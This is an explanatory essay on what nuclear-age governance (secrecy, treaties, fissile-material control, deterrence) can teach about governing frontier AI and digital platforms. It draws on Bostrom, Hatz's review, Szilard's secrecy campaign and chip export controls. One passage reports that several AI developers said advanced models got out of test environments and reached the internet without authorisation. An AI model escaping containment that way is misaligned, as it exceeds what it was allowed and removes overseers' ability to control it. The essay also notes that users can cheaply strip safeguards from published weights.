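# Lessons from the nuclear age for governing AI and large digital platforms

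## What makes a technology hard to survive, and how did the bomb become the first case?

Nuclear weapons are explosives that get their energy from splitting or fusing atomic nuclei. The United States built the first ones during the Second World War and dropped two on Japanese cities in August 1945. No state has used one in war since, and only nine states now possess them. To control them, governments have developed treaties, inspections, an international agency, secrecy rules, threats of retaliation, and locks on the weapons themselves. People who worry about artificial intelligence (AI), and some who worry about social networks, now look for measures they can copy. How much they can copy depends on what kind of problem the bomb was and why each measure worked.

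People make most technologies safer by learning from failures. After a boiler bursts, engineers study the wreck and build a safer one. A technology is hard to survive when society cannot rely on this kind of learning, because the first large failure could do irreversible harm on a very large scale and leave too little time to learn from it.

In *Averting Catastrophe*, a study of how the United States regulated toxic chemicals, civilian nuclear power and other hazards, Morone and Woodhouse (1988) explain why these features matter. Decisions about complex problems start out so uncertain that errors are inevitable, and people improve by noticing them. This process fails when a single trial exposes whole regions or the entire globe, when the damage lasts for centuries (as in a poisoned aquifer), or when news of the error comes late, as with the pesticide DDT, where persuasive evidence of harm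 took some twenty-five years to accumulate. It can also fail because events move too fast. A nuclear war could be over within hours, leaving too little time to correct errors. According to *Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the UCLA Law Review, scholars have recognised since the 1970s that the conditions for knowing a technology's risks conflict with the conditions for controlling it.

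This reasoning had led Morone and Woodhouse to expect disasters, but they found that the civilian technologies they studied had caused no catastrophe in the United States up to the late 1980s. They allow that this may be partly luck, or that some harms had yet to appear. But they also found that regulators, instead of relying on trial and error, had limited damage in advance, assumed the worst, and tested before wide use. So a technology with all three features can still be managed, but it needs a substitute for learning from disaster.

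The bomb posed that difficulty before anyone had set one off. In 1942 Edward Teller, a physicist on the American bomb project, wondered whether the heat of a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere. Calculations indicated that it would not, and the first test, in July 1945, confirmed this. In *Existential Risks*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2002) counts that test as the first man-made risk to the whole species, because he judges the risk by what people knew when they made the decision. The physicists had to rely on calculations because they could not test for ignition without risking the catastrophe itself. Such calculations can be wrong. Before the American hydrogen bomb test called Castle Bravo, in 1954, scientists predicted a yield of 6 megatons (the energy of 6 million tons of TNT), within a range of 4 to 8. The bomb yielded 15 megatons because one of the two forms of lithium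 in it, which they had assumed would contribute nothing, contributed heavily.

A war fought with later nuclear arsenals fits the definition better than a single atomic bomb does. Hiroshima and Nagasaki were catastrophes for the people in them, but the rest of the world survived and drew lessons. Bostrom doubted that even all-out nuclear war would certainly end humanity, but held that it was enough that nobody could be sure it wouldn't. A technology can also be "hard to survive" without causing extinction. In later work Bostrom set a lower bar, the "devastation" of civilisation, which he defined as the death of 15 per cent of the world's population or a fall of more than half in world economic output lasting over a decade.

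### Von Neumann: no cure for progress

John von Neumann's *Can We Survive Technology?* (1955) is an early and still unusually bleak account of why such technologies resist control. Von Neumann, a mathematician who had worked on the bomb and on early computers, was then a member of the US Atomic Energy Commission. The Free Press recounts that Fortune had commissioned the essay for an otherwise cheerful series on what America would be like in 1980.

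He began by observing that for two centuries faster machines had mostly let states and firms operate over larger areas, and that the tensions of industrial growth had spread outwards as they expanded. By 1955 the effects of technology were approaching a global scale, so the tensions had nowhere further to spread.

Von Neumann called banning the most dangerous inventions a "pseudosolution". The techniques that create the danger are useful or closely related to useful ones, as nuclear explosives are to nuclear power, and the more useful they are, the more they can destabilise. Attempts to separate secret military science from open science succeed for perhaps five years. A ban would have to hold worldwide, because each state could gain a military advantage by cheating. An authority strong enough to enforce it could exist only if the world had already settled its political quarrels. He also thought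 a prohibition on invention was contrary to the spirit of the industrial age.

Von Neumann thought abolishing war was a better answer, but he doubted that fear of destruction would be enough to bring it about. That left "a long sequence of small, correct decisions", and he refused to prescribe anything more specific than patience, flexibility and intelligence.

He expected large-scale control of the climate within a few decades and thought energy might become free, but neither happened. His case against bans is also much stronger for knowledge than for objects. No government has erased the knowledge of fission, but governments have agreed to cap missile launchers and stop atmospheric tests, and these partial measures look rather like the piecemeal decisions he had in mind. His advice to make "correct" decisions is hard to follow because, with most technologies, people get there by making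 incorrect ones first, and here a single large mistake might be disastrous.

### A bomb that anyone could make

Von Neumann wrote almost nothing about how hard it is to get the ingredients for a bomb, but Bostrom built a thought experiment around that difficulty in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019). The physicist Leo Szilard conceived of the nuclear chain reaction in September 1933. Physicists later established that turning the idea into a weapon takes several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, fissile materials that are difficult and expensive to produce. Less than one per cent of natural uranium is the isotope that a bomb needs, so a state must run the uranium through long chains of centrifuges to concentrate that isotope. A state that wants plutonium must separate it chemically from used reactor fuel.

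Suppose instead that sending an electric current through a piece of metal between two sheets of glass had been enough to set off a nuclear explosion. Szilard would want to keep this quiet, but to persuade other physicists not to publish, he would have to tell them why, which would spread the secret. The US government might close every physics department, but the expelled students would wonder why, and some would guess right. Scientists abroad would discover the method independently. The remaining option would be to confiscate all glass, metal and batteries. Even in Bostrom's optimistic version, people abandon the cities, the authorities monitor every household through informers and police raids, and anyone caught with banned materials can be executed on the spot.

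The argument holds even if very few people want destruction. If one person in ten million would use such a bomb (an invented figure), a world of eight billion would contain 800 such people. Bostrom's conclusion does depend on how easy the weapon is to build. He grants that if a bomb took five semi-skilled people a year to build and yielded only a few kilotons, most cities would probably escape, and the world might not count as vulnerable.

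His general hypothesis is that some level of technology would make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely unless the world's political condition changes first. He describes today's condition as one in which states can police their own people only imperfectly, there is no reliable way to solve global problems, and people's motives vary widely. He leaves open whether the hypothesis is true, but thinks it unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

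The historical point does not depend on the hypothesis. Bostrom gives treaties and anti-proliferation efforts part of the credit for there being only nine nuclear states. But those efforts could focus on a scarce material that was made in large plants and that inspectors could weigh. If a bomb had not required such a material, it is hard to see what a treaty could have controlled.

### From fission to nine nuclear states

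Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann split uranium in Berlin in December 1938. The United States tested the first bomb in July 1945 and used two in August. A 1946 plan for international control failed, and the Soviet Union tested its own bomb in 1949. Britain, France and China had the bomb by 1964, and India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea acquired it later. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) began work in 1957. In 1962 the United States and the Soviet Union came close to war over Soviet missiles in Cuba. The main treaties came after that: the Partial Test Ban Treaty (1963), the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons, or NPT (1968), the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty and the first Strategic Arms Limitation agreement (1972), its successor (1979), the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty (1987), START (1991), the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty (1996) and New START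 (2010), which expired in February 2026. World stocks peaked at about 70,000 warheads in 1986, by the count Bostrom uses.

### Four separate tasks

"Managing nuclear weapons" is a loose phrase for four tasks, all of which appear in *The Path to AI Arms Control* by the former US secretary of state Henry Kissinger and the political scientist Graham Allison (2023).

Arms control means agreed limits between rivals on the weapons they hold, test or deploy. Washington and Moscow bargained over launchers and missile defences while each was still trying to get ahead. Nonproliferation is the effort to stop more states or groups from acquiring the weapon. The two rivals shared an interest in this because a new nuclear state might threaten either of them. Deterrence means preventing an attack by threatening damage out of proportion to any gain. It requires the means to retaliate and a believable will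 to do so, which is why the United States spread its weapons across submarines, bombers and land-based missiles. Accident prevention means stopping launches that no leader has ordered. The best-known device is the permissive action link, an electronic lock that keeps a weapon inert until someone enters the right code.

Success at one task can help or hurt another. American promises to defend allies were a form of deterrence and also gave those allies less reason to build bombs. But the United States for a time kept nuclear bombers constantly in the air so that a surprise attack could not destroy them all, and Bostrom notes that this raised the risk of an accidental or unauthorised strike.

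Proposals for AI fall into the same four categories. Keeping advanced chips from other countries is nonproliferation, while a mutual cap on training by the United States and China would be arms control. Threatening to disable a rival's data centre is an attempt at deterrence, and testing a model before release is accident prevention. Citing "the nuclear precedent" for one of these does not support the other three.

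### What an AI model is, and what a platform is

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. To make one, a developer buys or rents many thousands of specialised chips, usually graphics-processing units, and links them in a data centre. The chips run a neural network, which is in effect a very large formula with billions of adjustable numbers called weights. The weights start out random. During training, the network receives a stretch of text and assigns probabilities to what comes next. The software then calculates how a small change in each weight would have made the right continuation more probable, and adjusts all the weights accordingly. This repeats over trillions of fragments of text, called tokens. Further training rewards answers that people rate highly or that pass a program's checks.

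The word compute refers to the quantity of calculation involved, counted in operations (FLOP), or to the chips that supply it. A common rule of thumb for training is

compute ≈ 6 × number of weights × number of tokens.

Training a model with 100 billion weights on 10 trillion tokens would take about 6 × 10²⁴ operations, which few organisations can afford. In *AI and the A-bomb*, Klyman and Piliero (2024) compare the chips that perform these operations to fissile material, because neither AI nor a bomb can be built without its physical input. They estimate that the United States and China control more than two-thirds of the world's supply of these chips.

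The likeness weakens once training ends. The finished weights are a file, and anyone with a copy can run the model on far fewer chips than it took to train. A developer that keeps the file on its own servers and sells access can watch for misuse and withdraw the service. Klyman and Piliero point out that once a developer publishes the weights, very little can stop the model from spreading, and users can cheaply remove its safeguards with some extra training. Copying a model requires no new training, whereas each additional bomb needs more fissile material. If a frontier model can do great harm, it is therefore closer to the real bomb while a developer is making it, and closer to Bostrom's glass-and-battery bomb once the weights are public.

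Experts disagree about that "if", and so about whether AI is a hard-to-survive technology. Leading machine-learning scientists signed a statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. Kissinger and Allison thought the prospect of catastrophe was compelling enough for governments to act, though they granted that nobody could answer the main questions with confidence. Klyman and Piliero accept that AI poses catastrophic risks, but say one way it differs from nuclear weapons is that it has not yet caused mass deaths. The case for putting AI in this class relies more on forecasts than the case for the bomb did after Hiroshima. Ordinary trial and error may do much to keep society safe if small AI failures come first and resemble the large one closely enough to teach people how to prevent it. The good record that Morone and Woodhouse found gives some support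 to that hope, though it comes from older technologies in one country.

A platform is a digital service, such as a social network, where very many people exchange content under rules set by its operator. The operator's software usually decides which posts each person sees first. Platforms meet the definition less clearly than AI does. Their reach is enormous, but the harms that critics attribute to them tend to build up gradually, researchers dispute the size of those harms, and an operator can change a ranking rule in a day. Platforms most plausibly resemble hard-to-survive technologies in their late feedback, which was also the problem with DDT. By the time the evidence of harm is persuasive, a great many people may have lived with the harm for years.

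## Who compares digital systems with nuclear weapons, and what can the comparison show?

Some of the best-known comparisons of AI with nuclear weapons come from people who build AI. In May 2023 Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, told the US Senate that the creation of the IAEA was a precedent for regulating a technology. The historian Röhrlich, in *Can nuclear history serve as a laboratory*, cites his testimony as an example of how often people invoke history when they debate the future of AI. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has also pointed to the IAEA, and Bill Gates likened the two technologies as early as 2019, according to AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance*. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, recommends the history *The Making of the Atomic Bomb* to his employees and has compared himself to Leo Szilard. Elon Musk has called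 AI much more dangerous than nuclear weapons. Ankit Panda and Christopher LaRoche, who both work on nuclear policy, collected several of these remarks in a September 2026 essay for Foreign Affairs, which the news site Minval carries in Russian. Critics of social networks also make the comparison, though less often.

Several of these executives use the comparison to ask for restraint. Altman wants an expert body with wide powers of inspection, and in June 2026 Amodei called on governments to stop companies from releasing risky models. Hundreds of researchers and executives signed the 2023 statement on extinction risk, which mentioned nuclear war to convey the scale of the danger. They did not recommend copying any particular nuclear measure.

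### The Manhattan Project as a model

American officials have drawn on a different episode, the Manhattan Project, the secret wartime programme that built the first bombs. In *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, an article for War on the Rocks, Gibbons (2026) traces the use of the phrase in recent policy. In 2024 a commission that advises Congress on China recommended a Manhattan Project-style programme "dedicated to racing to and acquiring" advanced AI. In February 2025 the energy secretary, Chris Wright, called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2". President Trump and the Department of Energy have since repeated the comparison, as Angry Planet's *The ‘AI as Nuclear Weapons’ Obsession* notes.

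The Manhattan Project is an awkward model for a race, and an official who cites it as a successful one leaves out how far behind Germany was. The project grew partly out of a letter of August 1939, which Szilard wrote and Albert Einstein signed, warning President Roosevelt that Germany might be building a bomb. Their fear was reasonable, since physicists in 1939 could not have known how the German effort would turn out. By the end of 1944 American investigators had found that Germany was nowhere near a bomb, but the project continued. Late in life Einstein called signing the letter his biggest regret.

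Szilard urged the United States to act before Germany did, but he also tried to persuade fellow physicists to keep quiet about fission. Amodei's comparison of himself to Szilard could therefore support either speeding up or holding back.

People also draw opposite lessons from arms control. Kissinger and Allison took the Cold War agreements as a reason for Washington and Beijing to negotiate over AI. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), an American think tank, published an argument that Beijing wants such agreements because it intends to cheat while the rule of law holds American firms to them, and that Soviet conduct during the Cold War followed the same pattern. In Townhall's *Nuclear Weapons Policy Taught Us How to Control Existential Technology* (2026), a former American nuclear officer combines the two positions. He wants the United States to stay ahead and refuse any freeze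 on frontier development, but also to negotiate a few red lines, such as a ban on letting AI authorise a strategic attack.

### What scholars take from the nuclear record

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that use nuclear history to draw lessons for AI. Hatz searched two academic databases, a preprint archive and the open web for English-language articles and reports that combined AI with terms such as "arms control" or "Atoms for Peace", then followed up their reference lists. Each work had to be mainly about AI risks or governance and draw explicitly on the nuclear domain, which she defined to include Cold War rivalry. She excluded works that barely engaged with a nuclear case or theory, made no recommendation for AI, or only argued for extending existing law to particular AI weapons.

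The review included only works that draw lessons from nuclear history, so its sample consists of writers who found the comparison worth making. The sample shows how they use the comparison but gives little evidence of how often it misleads. The review was also restricted to works in English, which leaves out most of what Chinese and Russian scholars may have written.

Hatz sorts the works into four problem areas, one of which is the early life of a transformative technology. Authors in this area study the years from the discovery of fission to the first failed attempts at international control, when scientists could see that a bomb was possible but nobody knew how to govern it. They ask what people can do before a dangerous technology exists, and how a crisis can briefly make radical proposals respectable.

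Another comparison concerns rivalry between states. Scholars in this area tend to agree that AI competition as a whole is not an arms race, because AI has uses throughout the economy, but they do see arms-race dynamics in military AI. Stafford and colleagues (2022) responded with a model that combines features of nuclear arms races and patent races. It takes the security dilemma, in which each side weighs its power against the risk of catastrophe, from the former, and uncertainty and the advantage of finishing first from the latter. In their model, spending on safety can increase the risk because it encourages faster deployment of less mature systems. Competition is particularly dangerous when the competitors are closely matched.

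The works on international institutions and agreements repeatedly discuss the idea of an IAEA for AI, but most of their authors say a direct copy would not work. Some expect a patchwork of overlapping bodies instead.

The writers on domestic safety regulation are the most hopeful, and they draw on civilian nuclear power rather than the bomb, often alongside aviation, medicines and finance. A nuclear operator must show in advance that its activities keep certain risks below a set threshold, and Wasil and colleagues would require the same of AI developers. Trout draws on nuclear liability law, which typically directs claims to the operator, limits their size, and requires insurance or a government guarantee. Ortega wants AI developers to decide beforehand which accidents and near misses they must report.

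Hatz's central finding is that much of what these authors learn from nuclear history does not depend on AI closely resembling the bomb. They borrow concepts such as deterrence and stability, which help them state exactly where AI differs. They find warnings in policies that failed, or that succeeded under conditions that do not hold for AI. The history also gives them some freedom to make bold proposals. Because statesmen in the 1940s seriously discussed handing atomic energy to an international body, a scholar can now propose an international monopoly on compute without sounding absurd.

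The warnings are probably the most solid of these gains, since one failure is enough to show that a plan can fail. A precedent for bold proposals is much weaker evidence. Governments considered international ownership but did not adopt it, which is evidence that such an idea can get a hearing in a crisis, but not that it would work.

Gibbons gives an example that supports Hatz's claim that a difference can be instructive. An American president can order a nuclear launch alone, and the head of an AI company can decide alone to release a powerful model. But voters choose the president, Congress can impeach him, and officers can refuse an unlawful order, whereas an AI executive answers to investors and shareholders. The difference shows that model releases lack a check, even if AI turns out to be much less dangerous than the bomb.

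### How good was the nuclear record?

People look to nuclear history for models because they believe that nuclear control succeeded. Panda and LaRoche think the comparison makes that record look better than it was. In 1963 President Kennedy predicted that 15 to 25 states would acquire the bomb within a decade. Only nine have it now, for reasons that go beyond the treaties. South Korea and Taiwan abandoned early programmes under intense pressure from the United States, which offered security guarantees and access to markets and threatened to end military support. Israeli air strikes destroyed the programmes of Iraq and Syria. Sweden and Switzerland stopped because of the cost, and Argentina and Brazil stopped after democratic reforms turned their foreign policy towards regional cooperation. South Africa built six warheads and dismantled them as apartheid ended. India, Pakistan, Israel and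 North Korea were determined to have the bomb, could withstand the pressure, and got it.

They are equally doubtful that the absence of nuclear war is an achievement. During the Cuban missile crisis, for instance, a Soviet submarine came close to firing a nuclear torpedo at American ships.

The treaties may still have helped. A treaty can give outside pressure a legal basis, and inspections can reassure neighbouring countries that they do not need their own bomb. But if Panda and LaRoche are right about South Korea and Taiwan, an AI treaty modelled on the NPT would reproduce perhaps half of the mechanism unless a great power were willing to enforce it.

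They also argue that the comparison hides three differences. Inspectors can track and account for nuclear material far better than they can the components of AI. States built and still control nuclear weapons, while private companies with strong commercial motives build most AI, and do so faster than states can regulate it. Nuclear technology has a fairly narrow range of uses, whereas AI is entering almost every part of the economy and security policy.

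A nuclear treaty binds the same governments that own the weapons, but a government that signed an AI treaty would first have to bring its own companies under control. A limit on nuclear explosives costs an economy almost nothing, while a broad limit on AI could affect hospitals, banks and armies at once. LaRoche and Panda (2026) conclude in *The Limits of the AI Nuclear Analogy* that governing AI at home is harder and more urgent than building international frameworks, and should come first. This fits with Hatz's finding that scholars are most optimistic about domestic regulation.

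Panda and LaRoche add that AI has had no equivalent of Hiroshima to turn fear into political action. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta have recently reported that advanced models got out of test environments and reached the internet without authorisation. These reports alarmed Washington, but the incidents did no large-scale harm, and Panda and LaRoche doubt they will produce lasting pressure for oversight.

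Röhrlich considers it too simple to say that the shock of Hiroshima convinced world leaders to stop the spread of the bomb. Several early figures believed they could not prevent its spread, and governments took more than a decade after the war to set up the first international nuclear authority. If she is right, even a visible AI disaster might not lead quickly to control.

Hatz and her critics barely disagree on the main point. Panda and LaRoche accept nuclear history as a source of inspiration but not as a template, and Hatz does not defend it as a template either. *Trust, but P(verify)* (Panda 2026), written with James McKeon, even identifies verification as an area where nuclear experience does help. They disagree mostly about which mistake is more likely. Hatz worries that critics will discard useful material because the technologies differ, while Panda and LaRoche worry that a partial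 and lucky success will make officials overconfident.

### Arguing from a single case

The nuclear age has happened only once, so even a perfectly accurate history of it cannot show how many states would have nuclear weapons without the NPT. People often use Kennedy's forecast as an estimate, but it may have been wrong. Hatz finds the same caution in the works she reviewed. Ord points out that history offers no direct counterfactuals, and Zaidi and Dafoe note that they have a sample of one.

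A little arithmetic makes the problem of luck clearer. Suppose, purely for illustration, that the chance of nuclear war had been a constant 1 per cent a year. The chance of getting through the 81 years since 1945 would have been

0.99⁸¹ ≈ 0.44,

or 44 per cent. At 2 per cent a year it would have been about 19 per cent. Eighty-one years without nuclear war are therefore quite compatible with a level of danger that nobody would call well managed.

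The nuclear history that people draw on is also selective. Governments kept much of the record secret, and people looking for models recall the agreements that states signed more readily than the ones they never reached. If the Cuban crisis had ended in war, few people would now recommend Cold War crisis management.

Anyone who compares AI with nuclear weapons must also choose which part of nuclear history to use. Modern War Institute's *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw* reports that experts and officials who discuss superintelligence (AI that would surpass people in every intellectual field) draw variously on the Manhattan Project, the brief American nuclear monopoly and Cold War deterrence. In *The AI panic needs some nuclear metaphors*, the columnist Kluth contrasts two images that lead to different policies. In 1953 J. Robert Oppenheimer, who had directed the laboratory that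 designed the bomb, likened the United States and the Soviet Union to two scorpions in a bottle, each able to kill the other only at the risk of its own life. Rational players who face this choice repeatedly can reach stability, and Kluth thinks deterrence worked this way. The strategist Thomas Schelling imagined two enemies holding matches in a room full of gasoline. Neither can credibly threaten to strike a match, but provocation or miscalculation may still start a fire.

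Kluth thinks gasoline is a better image for AI than scorpions. The gasoline image would lead a government to worry first about accidents and loss of control, while the scorpion image would lead it to seek a secure means of retaliation. *Today's AI Threat*, from CISAC, a security research centre at Stanford, instead proposes a comparison with nuclear winter, the global cooling that smoke from burning cities might cause. It warns that equating AI with the sudden effects of a nuclear attack could revive the all-or-nothing thinking that made the arms race so dangerous.

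People can also agree on the episode but disagree about its lesson. The former officer writing in Townhall says the 1946 plan for international control failed because a leading country can't be asked to give up its advantage for a promise, which favours keeping the lead. Boudreaux and colleagues, in a study that Hatz reviews, conclude that the Soviet Union saw the plan as an attempt to make American dominance permanent, and that rivals will never see a proposal that locks in one country's lead as fair. Their conclusion favours sharing some of that lead.

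### The transfer test

Examining one nuclear instrument at a time is more useful than deciding whether AI "is like" nuclear weapons in general, which would settle none of these disputes. The transfer test consists of three questions: what condition made the instrument work, whether the digital system meets that condition, and, if not, whether a substitute exists. An instrument can pass this test even if the two technologies otherwise have little in common, and it can fail even where the dangers are equally great.

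Why an instrument worked is usually the hardest thing to establish, because any single case is hard to interpret. Its success may also have depended on politics. Röhrlich points out that the nuclear regime consists of the instruments that states were willing to accept, which were not always the most reliable ones.

Control of fissile material worked in large part because the material is indispensable and scarce, and because its radioactivity helps inspectors find it. Advanced chips meet these conditions only partly. Few firms can make them, but they give off no telltale radiation. Tracking chips from the factory through sales records is a plausible substitute. But the release of trained weights has no direct nuclear parallel, and Sastry and colleagues (2024), another of the works in Hatz's review, acknowledge that it could undermine controls on hardware.

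## Can secrecy keep a dangerous technology from spreading?

Leo Szilard wanted to keep the chain reaction secret years before anyone knew that uranium could split. He patented the idea in 1934 and persuaded the British government to keep the patent secret. In 1935 he suggested to the head of physics at Oxford that researchers in England, America and one or two other countries share dangerous results only with one another. Leading British physicists found scientific secrecy alien and thought his reaction unworkable. They were right about the versions he then had in mind. Weart, in *Scientists with a secret* (1976), used letters, cables and interviews to reconstruct what happened when Szilard tried again.

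### The failed pact of 1939

News of fission reached New York in January 1939. A bomb would be possible only if each splitting nucleus released enough neutrons to split more than one other, so that the reaction would grow. Szilard asked Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University, to keep the work quiet, and Fermi answered "Nuts!" Fermi thought a chain reaction so unlikely that the cautious course was to play down the possibility, while Szilard thought it more cautious to assume that it would happen.

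On 2 February Szilard wrote to Frédéric Joliot-Curie in Paris that he might cable later about keeping such results secret. Fermi wrote to Paris two days later and did not mention secrecy. No cable came, so in March the French group published its finding that fission releases neutrons. The Columbia group had found the same by then. On 15 March German troops marched into what remained of Czechoslovakia, and a few days later Fermi reluctantly agreed to hold back the Columbia papers.

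At the end of the month Szilard's friend Victor Weisskopf cabled a proposal to Paris. Physicists would still send papers to journals to establish who had discovered what first, but the journals would delay printing them. Laboratories in America, Britain, France and Denmark would exchange manuscripts privately. Patrick Blackett and John Cockcroft agreed to support the plan in Britain, and a group at the Carnegie Institution in Washington promised to cooperate. The organisers also recruited the editor of the *Physical Review*, who saw nearly every important American physics paper. Niels Bohr doubted that truly important results would stay secret but went along with the plan.

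Joliot-Curie's group refused to withhold its results, and most of its reasons were sensible given what it knew. Joliot-Curie believed in open science. He and his colleagues could not imagine every laboratory keeping to an unprecedented pact, promoted as far as they knew by two refugees on the fringes of Columbia. If others published first, the group might lose the money it needed to develop nuclear power. They expected copies of withheld papers to reach Germany and the Soviet Union anyway, and a mistaken press report had led them to think that the Washington group had already announced the key result. In April they published an estimate of three to four neutrons per fission (the true figure is about 2.5), which convinced many physicists that a chain reaction was a real possibility. Weart credits this paper with prompting official research programmes in Britain and Germany, and perhaps in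 the Soviet Union.

The French refusal alone was enough to defeat the plan, but the plan might not have gained much time even with French agreement. Ord (2022) reports in *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb* that once fission was public, Fermi, Joliot-Curie and Robert Oppenheimer each independently saw the possibility of a chain reaction within about a week.

### What physicists withheld in 1940

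After war broke out, scientists in Britain, France and Germany stopped publishing on fission, but American journals kept publishing research on it. Szilard asked the US government's uranium committee to act, and an admiral at one of its meetings suggested that the physicists censor themselves. Szilard held back his own paper, which argued that a reactor would probably work. Fermi had measured that carbon absorbs hardly any neutrons, so it could serve as a reactor's moderator, the material that slows neutrons. Columbia kept the result secret, overruling Fermi, who was angry. In May, Louis Turner of Princeton agreed to withhold a paper predicting that reactors would produce a new fissionable element, plutonium.

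In June two Berkeley physicists published the first step towards making plutonium without noticing its connection to fission. Protests over the paper helped Gregory Breit, a physicist at the University of Wisconsin, who was setting up a committee to screen papers on fission before journals printed them. Breit held a position in the National Academy of Sciences that Szilard had lacked, and the fall of France changed many minds. He also promised authors that their papers would eventually be published with the original date. According to APS News (2024), the papers on the discovery of plutonium came out in April 1946.

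The effect of this censorship is hard to judge. Weart thinks publishing the carbon measurement might conceivably have changed the course of the war. German scientists wrongly concluded that carbon absorbed too many neutrons and turned to heavy water, which they never got enough of. But Ord reports that Soviet physicists published graphite's properties in the *Physical Review* in 1940, and that the countries that needed the result appear to have missed it. He also dates the German idea of a plutonium bomb to July 1940, about two months after Turner withheld his paper.

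Katja Grace studied Szilard's efforts for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which works on risks from AI, to check the popular story that he foresaw the danger and successfully reduced it. According to MIRI's summary, *New report* (2015), his efforts probably slowed the German project in expectation, but this may not have mattered much because Germany fell far behind for unrelated reasons. Hatz reads Grace's verdict as limited or ambiguous success at best. The campaign's longest-lasting product may have been a system of security review. In *Interview with Alex Wellerstein*, the historian told Grace that the failed pact created the first serious system of this kind among physicists, which grew by stages into the military secrecy of the Manhattan Project. The people who set it up expected it to be temporary.

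### Silence, spies and the cost of secrecy

Secrecy can itself reveal that a technology is being developed. In 1942 Georgy Flerov, a Soviet physicist serving in the Red Army, noticed that articles on nuclear topics had disappeared from recent foreign journals. He concluded that Western scientists were working on a bomb and wrote to Stalin urging him to build one, as Scientific Russia's *В 1913 году родился русский физик Георгий Флёров* recounts. His letter was probably not decisive. The Wilson Center Digital Archive attributes Stalin's decision to start a small programme, in late 1942 or early 1943, to intelligence reports as well as to his scientists. Högselius and Klüppelberg's *Bomb Geographies* also traces the Kremlin's interest to intelligence.

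Ord tells a similar story about the official American account of the project, which the government published in August 1945 to make clear which facts were still secret. The first edition contained a sentence about reactor poisoning, in which by-products of fission absorb neutrons and can suppress the reaction. The editors cut it from the second edition. Soviet readers compared the two editions sentence by sentence and inferred from the cut that the problem was important.

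But the Soviet Union relied mostly on spies. In September 1941 John Cairncross, private secretary to a British minister, passed on a summary of Britain's secret study of the bomb, about two months after the study was completed. In October 1945 Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the American bombs, supplied a very detailed description of the plutonium bomb. By one Soviet estimate, spies supplied 10,000 typewritten pages in total.

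Ord infers that even from a group with security as tight as Los Alamos's, key ideas would leak within roughly two months to two years. He therefore thinks AI developers would fail if they built more powerful systems first and worked out safety just before reaching general intelligence, as some people have suggested, because rivals would be so close behind that there would be almost no time for safety work. Safety research would have to proceed alongside the rest. He concedes that the Soviet spies' success may have been unusual, since they were often committed communists helping a wartime ally, to which the United States was openly sending industrial information. He still guesses that spying will keep working well for whoever tries it.

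The Soviet atomic bomb program suggests a limit to how much stolen ideas can speed up a weapons program. Historians often estimate that spying saved the Soviet Union one to two years, yet its first test still came four years after the American one.

Secrecy also harms the side that keeps it. Zaidi and Dafoe, whose work Hatz reviews, argue that it can severely damage deliberation within organisations and undermine the trust that cooperation requires. In the American programme, for example, the head of the uranium committee filed the British study away without showing it to his scientists, and a visitor from the British programme had to travel to the United States to find out why nobody had replied. Vannevar Bush, who led American wartime research, later told the atomic scientists not to discuss policy. Ord calls shutting them out a large mistake, since much of the best early thinking about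 nuclear policy came from scientists. Bush himself warned President Truman in September 1945 that the country could not keep scientific secrets from Russia without also keeping them from most American scientists.

An AI laboratory faces the same trade-off if it hides how its models fail as well as how it trains them. Outsiders could not then check its safety claims or help correct its errors.

### Why stolen plans were not enough

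A bomb design is of little use without fissile material, and producing that material took most of the Manhattan Project's budget. Oak Ridge, which enriched uranium, took 60 per cent of the money and Hanford, which made plutonium, took 20 per cent. Los Alamos, which designed the bomb, took only 4 per cent. At its peak the project employed about 125,000 people, many of them building plants. The spy Klaus Fuchs could pass on what Los Alamos had worked out, but the Soviet Union still had to build its own equivalents of Oak Ridge and Hanford.

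The Soviet Union also had to find uranium. Ore that its forces took from Germany brought forward its first plutonium reactor by about a year. By the end of the war, Britain and the United States controlled about 90 per cent of the world's high-grade ore. The plants were a more lasting obstacle than the uranium because, as Ord points out, low-grade ore is too plentiful for that control to have lasted.

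A thief who copies an AI model's weights gets nearly the whole product without paying to train it. This is closer to stealing enriched uranium than to stealing a design, except that the owner still has the original and the thief can make more copies.

### How models spread, and what chip controls can do

Export controls on chips are the closest AI equivalent to denying a rival enriched uranium. In October 2022 the United States banned sales to China of high-end AI chips and the equipment needed to make the most advanced ones. CyberScoop's 2023 article *Does the world need an arms control treaty for AI?* reports that Washington won support from the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan. These countries have leverage because so few companies can design or produce the most advanced chips. Taiwan's TSMC dominates production and depends on machines from the Dutch firm ASML, while the American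 firm Nvidia dominates design.

Chip controls do little to prevent the theft of a model's weights. Paul Scharre, a defence analyst at the Center for a New American Security, told CyberScoop that one person leaking a model would be enough. Developers have to prevent leaks and theft through their own security, and the US government has briefed leading AI companies on how to defend themselves. Once the weights are stolen, a shortage of chips limits only how much the thief can do with them. The shortage would hinder a state that wanted to run the model on a vast scale or use it to develop a better one, but a small group that wanted help with one attack might need very few chips.

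AI models can spread without theft, because some developers publish the weights themselves. In May 2026, Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, estimated that open models lagged four months behind closed ones. At that pace, a company that withheld a dangerous model in January could expect somebody to publish one of similar overall ability by May. The lag for a particular dangerous skill might be longer or shorter. But four months is far shorter than the four years between the first American and Soviet bombs, which suggests that one company's restraint delays the spread very little unless other developers hold back too.

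Chip export controls might lengthen that lag by slowing foreign developers who publish their models. But they cannot recall a model that is already public or stop a domestic company from publishing its own. AI Frontiers adds that if open models become good enough for most business, criminal and military purposes, states will have much less reason to stockpile restricted chips.

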